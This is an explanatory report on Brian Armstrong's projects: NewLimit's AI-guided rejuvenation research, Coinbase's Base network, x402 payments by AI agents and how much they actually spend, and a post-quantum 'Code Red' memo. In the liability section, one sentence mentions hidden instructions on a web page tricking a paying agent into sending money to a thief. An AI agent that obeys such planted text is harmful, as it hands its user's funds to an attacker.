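Humans have about 2,000 transcription factors, and there are roughly 9 × 10^16 ways to choose six of them. NewLimit puts the number of plausible sets at more than 10^16, far too many to test. It therefore built an AI system called Ambrosia to predict which genes a given set would make more or less active in an old cell, whether the cell would work better, and whether it would keep its type.

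The company's researchers make thousands of the sets, attach a different DNA "barcode" to each, and deliver them together to a large pool of old cells. They separate the cells that behave more youthfully and read their barcodes to find out which sets those cells received. They then add the results to Ambrosia's training data and repeat the process. Human liver cells work badly in a dish, so NewLimit studies them in mice whose livers contain human cells.

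Ambrosia more than doubles the rate of discovery compared with other methods of choosing, according to NewLimit's *2025 Year in Review*. In 2026 the company began training it on several cell types at once. NewLimit's *2026 May // June Progress Update* reports that the new version predicted effects in blood vessel cells as well as a specialised model did, with a third of the blood vessel data. That could make it cheaper to start on a new organ, but it does not shorten the animal studies and human trials that follow, which are the slow part of making a drug.

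By the end of 2025 NewLimit had found more than 600 sets that made the gene activity of old cells look young, 36 that restored some youthful function, and 16 that treated disease in animals. It had chosen one as a candidate drug. The drop from 600 to 36 is a reason to be cautious about claims based on gene activity alone, though the company may not have tested every set for function.

#### Animal results and the first trials

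The candidate is for the liver, and in animals it protected old livers from alcohol damage and helped them regrow after surgery. NewLimit saw no tumours or liver toxicity, even well above the effective dose. Old animals given alcohol normally sleep for hours, but treated ones behaved more like young animals, a difference "you could see with your naked eye", Kimmel said in Fierce Biotech's *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M*.

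No one has taken the drug yet. NewLimit plans its first trial for 2027, in patients with fatty livers, and expects to give the medicine as a monthly infusion. Early trials of this kind mainly test safety. Kimmel has said that the drug contains fewer than ten transcription factors but has not disclosed which ones, so other laboratories cannot easily check the results. *NewLimit*, a profile on the longevity website Lifespan.io, criticizes the company's progress reports as hard to follow and says it is unclear whether some of the 2025 discoveries were new or repeats of earlier ones.

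Another company, Life Biosciences, has already begun treating patients with partial reprogramming. In April 2026 a doctor in California injected its treatment into the eye of a man with glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded the health company Optispan, told Scientific American's *World-first* that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", and that the eye was a sensible place to begin because a failure there is less likely to kill. NewLimit will begin with the liver, where it has less room for error. However, its mRNA should disappear by itself, whereas Life Biosciences uses a virus to deliver genes that an antibiotic switches on.

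Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Cell Reprogramming*, describe it as mostly preclinical, with poor delivery and long-term tumour risk among the main obstacles. In June 2026 Armstrong said that NewLimit had a prototype drug that "reverses the age of some human cells". That claim is defensible if "age" means the gene activity and functions that NewLimit measures. Nobody has shown that such a treatment gives a person more healthy years. When Fortune (2023) asked Armstrong how many it might add, he declined to predict.

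Investors have funded NewLimit without that evidence. The company raised $40 million in May 2023, $130 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $810 million, and $45 million that October at about $1.6 billion. In June 2026 Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, led a $435 million round at $3.1 billion.

### Base

Armstrong is involved in Base as chief executive of Coinbase, which owns it. Jesse Pollak, a Coinbase engineer, led the project. Coinbase announced Base in February 2023 and opened it to the public that August.

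Base is a "layer-2" network, meaning it runs on top of another network, Ethereum. Like Bitcoin, Ethereum keeps a shared list of transactions, but its computers also run programs. USDC on Ethereum is one of these programs, and it keeps a table of who owns how many tokens. Thousands of computers repeat every step, so space is scarce and fees rise when many people want to use it. Base processes transactions separately and records them on Ethereum in compressed batches.

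#### One payment, step by step

Suppose Ana, from the earlier bitcoin example, wants to send Ben 20 USDC on Base.

1. Ana's wallet writes an instruction to the USDC program on Base to move 20 tokens to Ben's address, and signs it with her private key. The instruction includes a fee, usually less than a cent.
2. The wallet sends it to the sequencer, a computer system that Coinbase operates. The sequencer checks the signature and Ana's balance, gives the payment a place in the queue and adds it to a block. Base makes a block every two seconds, so Ben sees the money almost at once.
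3. Coinbase's software compresses the payment together with many others and posts the batch to Ethereum. All the users in the batch share the cost. Ethereum keeps the full data for about 18 days, long enough for other people to copy it and work out Base's balances for themselves.
4. The software also posts a short fingerprint of all the balances on Base. Ethereum's computers do not recalculate every payment. They accept the fingerprint after a waiting period in which others can dispute it.

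Ben can spend his USDC on Base without waiting for the last step. The delay affects people moving assets back to Ethereum through Base's own bridge, which used to take seven days. Miller (2026) reported in *Understanding the Beryl Upgrade and Its Implications for Base's Token Launch* that an upgrade scheduled for 25 June 2026 would cut this to five. USDC can also move faster by another route, because Circle can destroy tokens on Base and issue new ones on Ethereum.

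#### What Coinbase earns

Coinbase keeps the difference between the fees that users pay and the cost of posting the batches. Until 2026 it shared some of this with the Optimism Collective, the group behind the free software it used to build Base. Under their agreement, Optimism was due the larger of 2.5 per cent of Base's fee revenue and 15 per cent of what was left after Ethereum's charges. It received just over $16 million in nearly three years, according to DL News' *Optimism token price plunges 25% as Coinbase cuts off DAO*. If the 15 per cent rule applied throughout, Base made a little over $100 million after those charges, less than Coinbase's average weekly revenue in 2024.

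The fees therefore matter less than the business Base can bring in. For example, Coinbase earns more from USDC when people hold more of it to make payments, including the payments Armstrong expects AI agents to make.

#### Who controls the network

Critics call Base centralised because Coinbase alone runs the sequencer, which puts transactions in order. Coinbase could delay a payment or choose whose goes first, and the network stops if Coinbase's computers fail. On 5 August 2025, Base produced no blocks for about half an hour after a switch to a backup sequencer went wrong.

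Coinbase answers that the sequencer has limited power. It cannot spend Ana's money because it does not have her private key. If it leaves out her transaction, she can submit it through Ethereum, and Base's rules then require the network to include it. Paul Grewal, Coinbase's chief legal officer, has also compared Base to Amazon's cloud service, which can run an exchange's software without being an exchange. This is a reasonable reply to the legal question of whether Base needs an exchange licence, but it implies that Base's users depend on Coinbase, as Amazon's cloud customers depend on Amazon to keep the machines running.

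Anyone who can change the programs that hold Base's assets on Ethereum could in principle take those assets. In April 2025, Base introduced a security council that includes outside members to approve such changes.

In February 2026 Coinbase announced that Base would replace Optimism's software with a single code base of its own and stop sharing revenue with Optimism. Coinbase wanted faster upgrades and less coordination with other teams. Optimism's token lost a quarter of its value. Catenaa's *Base Layer 2 to Exit Optimism, Move to Unified Base-Operated Stack* (2026) reports that the code would stay open for anyone to use and that Base planned to add an independent signer to its security council. The signer would provide some outside oversight, but Coinbase still gained control over the software's direction.

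#### Token plans and usage

Coinbase had long said that it did not plan to issue a token for Base. In September 2025 Pollak and Armstrong said they were exploring one. Armstrong thought a token could help decentralise the network but said there were no definite plans. In June 2026 Miller still described a launch as a hope. That month's upgrade introduced B20, which is a template that other issuers can use for stablecoins and similar assets, not a token for Base itself.

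People had about $3.85 billion deposited in financial apps on Base in February 2026, according to Unchained. That made Base one of the largest layer-2 networks, though the figure rises and falls with crypto prices and does not measure how many people use Base for payments.

In July 2025 Coinbase tried to attract a wider public by turning its self-custody wallet into the Base App, which combined payments with a social media feed where users could trade posts as tokens. It restored the old name, Coinbase Wallet, in September 2026. The Block's *Coinbase rebrands Base App back to Coinbase Wallet* (2026) calls the social experiment a disappointment, and notes that the wallet now works with more than ten networks, including one from the rival broker Robinhood. Base's plan for 2026 focused on stablecoin payments, software developers and tokenised assets such as shares. Armstrong was still promoting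 tokenised assets in November, when he said they could play a larger role on Base, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Links Base Network to Tokenized Assets* (2026).

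## How Armstrong came to argue that AI agents need crypto, 2023 to 2026

### His views on AI policy

Armstrong's early public statements about AI were about regulation, not payments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI models for at least six months. Armstrong called this a bad idea. He said that no expert could settle the matter, that the good in AI outweighed the bad, and that people should be wary of anyone who wanted to centralize control of it.

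That September he wrote that AI "should not be regulated". According to BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Brian Armstrong Argues Against AI Regulation*, he wanted progress "as fast as possible", partly for national security, and thought regulation killed competition and innovation even when lawmakers meant well. He argued that software and the internet had done well with little regulation. He proposed to protect people by decentralising AI and making it open source, so that outsiders could see how it worked.

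Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied that the same argument would have been disastrous if applied to airlines. This is a strong objection to rejecting all regulation, since airlines grew enormously under strict safety laws, but it does not settle which laws AI needs. A drawback of Armstrong's alternative is that developers cannot take back a published model if it turns out to be dangerous.

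Armstrong does not seem to have changed his mind in public. In March 2026 he told David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, that policymakers must "strike the right balance", but *Coinbase CEO Says Banking Rules Aren't Built for AI* (Basu, 2026) shows that he was talking about financial rules. He was campaigning for a crypto law at the time while wanting none for AI. The two positions are less inconsistent than they sound, because crypto companies already faced old securities laws and hoped a new law would treat them better.

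### From a test payment to Coinbase for Agents

On 30 August 2024 Armstrong announced that Coinbase had seen its first payment from one AI agent to another. The payment was for "AI tokens", the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, Armstrong said that agents "cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets", and that they could now use USDC on Base to pay people, shops or each other.

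The payment probably moved no real money. BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Announces Its First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction on Base Sepolia Network* (2024) reports that it ran on Base Sepolia, a copy of Base where developers test software with worthless tokens. It also says the agent's wallet was funded by a "faucet", which gives out these tokens for free. Armstrong's post mentioned only Base. The test still showed that software could sign a payment by itself, but it didn't show that anyone wanted to buy something this way.

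His post also listed things that agents could not do without money, such as renting computers from Amazon, booking a hotel or reading a scientific article behind a paywall. Coinbase then built products to solve this problem. On 8 November 2024 it launched AgentKit, a set of tools for developers who want to connect an agent to a blockchain. AgentKit works with any AI model, according to Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024). In May 2025 the company launched x402, a payment protocol that lets software pay for a web resource while requesting it.

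Coinbase then launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. In a blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the company complained that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". On 9 March Armstrong wrote on X that more AI agents than humans would "very soon" be making transactions. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) points out that his solution was a product Coinbase had launched a month earlier.

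In June, Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets customers connect assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to their Coinbase accounts. The assistant can then trade crypto or pay for services. A customer can ask for one recommendation, order a trade every day for a week, or describe a strategy and let the assistant carry it out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026).

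By then some people were telling crypto companies to move into AI instead. Armstrong rejected this in late July as "zero sum, scarcity thinking". He compared crypto to electricity, which other technologies depend on, and predicted that agents would eventually make far more transactions a day than all humans combined. PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms' AI Pivots* (2026) also quotes his prediction that agents would borrow money for their own projects and handle people's taxes and bills. EconoTimes' *Armstrong Says Agentic Finance Could Shape Finance's Future* (2026) reports that he was more careful in November, when he called agentic finance, his term for financial services used by AI agents, a major focus but still at an early stage.

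### The argument and a one-cent purchase

Armstrong has made roughly the same argument since 2024:

1. AI agents will make more transactions than people do.
2. Agents cannot pass know-your-customer checks, so they cannot open bank accounts or get credit cards.
3. Anyone or anything with a private key can use a crypto wallet.
4. Agents will therefore pay with crypto, mostly stablecoins.

Another argument, about cost, is easier to follow with an example. Suppose an agent is planning a delivery route and wants a traffic report that costs one cent. Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025), in *Introducing x402*, describe how it would pay:

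1. The agent's software asks a server for the report.
2. The server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and the tokens it accepts. Engineers reserved this code for web payments in the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it.
3. The agent's wallet signs a message authorising a transfer of 0.01 USDC. The software repeats its request with the signed message attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and sends the payment to Base or another network. Coinbase runs one such service. The facilitator pays the network fee, so the agent needs only USDC.
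5. The server sends the report and a confirmation of the payment.

The agent does not need a username, a subscription or a card number. Coinbase charges nothing for the first 1,000 of these transactions each month and a tenth of a cent for each one after, so a seller keeps at least 0.9 cents of a one-cent sale. The payments company Stripe charges American sellers 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents for an online card payment, according to Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026* (2026). That card fee would be 30 times the price of a one-cent sale.

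That comparison slightly overstates x402's advantage. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the network fees for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base at about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. If Coinbase's costs are typical, it loses money on the service, though even 0.26 cents is far less than 30 cents.

The better alternative to x402 is a prepaid balance. A customer who buys $10 of credit by card costs the seller 59 cents in fees. If an agent spends the credit one cent at a time, the fee is about 0.06 cents per purchase, which is less than Coinbase charges. But someone has to open an account with the seller and leave $10 there. This is fine for a service the agent uses all day, but impractical for buying one report from each of a thousand sellers. The cost argument for crypto is therefore strongest for small, occasional purchases from unfamiliar sellers.

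### Do agents need their own wallets?

Armstrong is right that software cannot pass an identity check. It has no passport and cannot sign a contract or accept legal liability. But an agent usually works for a person or company that can do all these things and can lend it an account. Coinbase for Agents itself works this way. The customer, whose identity Coinbase has already checked, connects an existing account and sets a spending limit. The agent can use the main balance or a separate portfolio from which it cannot see the customer's other holdings. A bank or card company could offer much the same arrangement.

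Card companies have started to do so. Visa's tool, Visa CLI, lets agents make card payments, according to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*. Stripe and Tempo, a payments blockchain, built a rival to x402 called the Machine Payments Protocol. With it, a user can approve a spending limit once and the agent can make many small payments without recording each one on a blockchain.

Armstrong told Solomon that identity rules would have to evolve as more people used AI. He also expects agents to "hold funds and pay for things on their own", and says they cannot wait three days for a wire transfer. The speed argument is weak, because card payments go through in seconds and many countries have instant bank transfers. Independence is a better argument, because an agent with no owner could not borrow anyone's card and a crypto wallet might be its only choice. However, the agents in his 2024 examples were booking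 hotels and renting computers for people, who could lend them a card.

Armstrong is right that a wallet needs only a private key, but an agent can't pay for anything until someone funds the wallet, and most people buy their crypto from an exchange that checks their identity. Coinbase's facilitator also blocks payments involving addresses that are under sanctions or have a high risk of crime. These checks make it harder to launder money through agents, but they bring back some of the gatekeeping that Armstrong says agents can avoid.

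The prediction that agents will make more transactions than people may well come true. An agent that pays separately for every piece of data could easily make thousands of payments a day. But a thousand one-cent payments total only $10, so agents could pass people in number of transactions while spending very little.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026) divides the market by payment size. Visa expects cards to suit purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, and stablecoins tiny payments between programs. Visa has an interest in keeping the larger payments, but the fees support dividing the market this way.

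x402 could succeed without crypto succeeding. Coinbase handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that looks after open-source software. In July the foundation announced that x402 would support payment types "ranging from traditional cards to stablecoins". Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe all belong to the group that now runs it.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

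If the agent buys the wrong report, or hidden instructions on a web page trick it into paying a thief, it is unclear under existing laws who is responsible. Visa lists four parties who might be: the customer, the company running the agent, the company that built the AI model, and the seller. In *When AI agents start making payments*, Rachael Kennedy, the editor of Payment Expert, raises a similar question about money laundering, since the checks against it assume that a human started the transaction.

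Cardholders can dispute a charge and often get their money back. Stablecoin Insider's *How to price an x402 API in USDC* notes that USDC payments have no such procedure once they settle. A spending limit caps the loss but does not recover the money. This hardly matters for a one-cent report, which nobody would dispute, but it is a serious disadvantage for a $600 flight. It is another reason to expect people to give their agents a card for larger purchases.

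Coinbase would profit if Armstrong turned out to be right. Michael Miller, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Covering Companies' *Coinbase and Cloudflare launch x402 Foundation to develop AI payment ecosystem* (2025) that x402 was part of the company's attempt to depend less on trading. The direct fees are tiny, since 200 million payments at a tenth of a cent each would bring in at most $200,000. Coinbase could make much more from the interest on USDC that agents hold and from the trades they make. Armstrong's stake in the outcome is a reason to check his predictions against what agents actually buy, but it does not make him wrong, and giving x402 away has let competitors use it too.

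### How much agents pay

A commonly reported figure is 100 million agent payments on Base. The number is plausible as a count of x402 payments, but blockchain records do not show whether an AI agent made them. A simple script can pay the same server every minute, and its payments look the same in those records as an agent's.

Several groups have counted x402 payments from these records, including Visa and Ling and colleagues. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), an academic study of agents on blockchains, also counts them, as does Hodge, of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, in *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026).

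| Count | What it covers | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, without known fake and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | Base, 21 facilitators | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | 5 cents |
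| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

The totals differ partly because the groups covered different networks, periods and facilitators. Ling and colleagues, for example, included 30 facilitators. All four totals are small. Coinbase's stablecoin income in the third quarter of 2026 was about six times the total payments Hodge found in more than a year.

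Most of the payments on Base were not ordinary purchases either. Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet got its money and where the payment went. They classed 21 per cent of payments as fictitious because the money went back to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those could be a legitimate company moving money between its customers' agents, but they are not evidence of demand from outside buyers. Only 15 per cent of payments reached somebody outside any group the researchers could identify.

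The fictitious payments made up 54 per cent of the value, leaving at most $20.3 million of real purchases. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a named service in Coinbase's own catalogue of x402 sellers. The true total lies between these figures, but they are too far apart to give a useful estimate. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to 811 addresses that could receive money, and only 249 of those had ever earned at least $10.

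A seller can inflate its sales by paying itself one cent millions of times. This costs almost nothing because facilitators cover the network fees, and it makes the seller look popular and may qualify it for rewards that depend on activity. The number of payments is therefore a poor measure of demand, especially when the company reporting it wants it to rise.

Hodge tried to separate agents from scripts. He first removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for wallets that made small payments of varying size. A stricter test also required months of activity and either payments to several sellers or an entry in a public register of agents. Wallets that passed accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge admits that he may have missed agents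 that buy the same thing repeatedly, but he still puts agents' current spending at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

Armstrong said in July that x402 powered most agent payments. This is hard to check, because payments that agents make with cards do not appear on a blockchain. Hodge also found that USDC made up 99.6 per cent of x402 value, which puts it far ahead of other crypto tokens there but does not show that it is ahead of cards. None of these measurements rules out rapid growth later, but they support Armstrong's own remark in November that agentic finance is at an early stage.

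### AI inside Coinbase

Armstrong has been more forceful about AI within his own company. In 2025 he told Coinbase's engineers to start using AI coding tools within a week, met on a Saturday with those who hadn't, and fired some who had no good excuse. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he later said, "I went rogue." This made engineers try the tools, but it could not show whether the tools improved their software.

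On 7 November 2026 Armstrong described the AI agents he uses. One acts as a chief of staff and coordinates lead agents for different areas of work, while others write and test code. The agents send their questions and proposals to a single queue, which he works through by voice and keyboard shortcut. People still review every change and run security checks, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Uses Personal Dashboard to Review AI Agent Work* (2026). He didn't estimate how much time or money the system saved.

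Armstrong still requires a human to approve his agents' code, while Coinbase sells Agentic Wallets as a way for agents to make payments without waiting for approval. The difference is reasonable for a one-cent purchase, since a bad change to an exchange's software could cost customers far more. It is harder to justify when an agent runs its own trading strategy with somebody's savings.

### The "Code Red" memo

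On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI models were solving mathematical problems once thought unsolvable. They said in a statement, quoted in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* (Roberts, 2026), that this had "real implications" for the systems that protect digital communications. In another statement, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Neither statement explained in any detail what had prompted the warning.

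Bitcoin fell by nearly 15 per cent, from close to $60,000 to just below $51,000. In 2023 Armstrong had wanted AI to progress as fast as possible, partly for national security. Now both the country's security agencies and people who owned crypto were worried about that progress.

Their concern was about private keys. A wallet uses its private key to calculate the matching public key. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curve cryptography, in which this calculation is easy but no known method can reverse it in a practical amount of time. If someone found a way, whether through an AI system or a quantum computer, they could work out the private key from the public one and spend the owner's money. "It's all just math," Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA employee, told Roberts.

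Some wallets are more exposed than others. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a scrambled form of the public key, and the key itself stays hidden until the owner spends from the address. On Ethereum and Base, anyone can work out a wallet's public key from its first signed transaction. An agent that keeps paying from the same wallet would therefore be exposed almost from the start, although it might not hold much money.

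On 3 December Armstrong published a memo telling staff he had declared a "Code Red" to speed up work on post-quantum protections. "There is no immediate threat," he wrote, but future discoveries could "shorten the timeline", according to Faisal (2026), in *Coinbase Declares 'Code Red' to Rush Post-Quantum Defences*. The security teams could take engineers from other projects. CFi.CN's *Coinbase CEO拉响量子安全红色警报* (2026) reports that Coinbase looks after about 12 per cent of all bitcoin, already keeps most of it at addresses whose public keys are hidden, and planned to strengthen protection of customers' assets further by the end of the year.

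There is no evidence that anyone has broken Bitcoin's cryptography. People became more nervous when someone moved 200 bitcoins out of four wallets that had been inactive for 17 years. But the coins went to a more modern wallet, which suggests that a long-time owner wanted better security. CFi.CN's *量子计算威胁逼近比特币 Coinbase CEO拉响红色警报* (2026) says that quantum computers cannot yet break Bitcoin.

Coinbase can move its customers' coins to safer addresses, but it cannot change Bitcoin's signature method by itself. The people who run the network's computers would have to adopt a new one. Owners who hold their own keys would then have to move their coins, which nobody can do if the key is lost.
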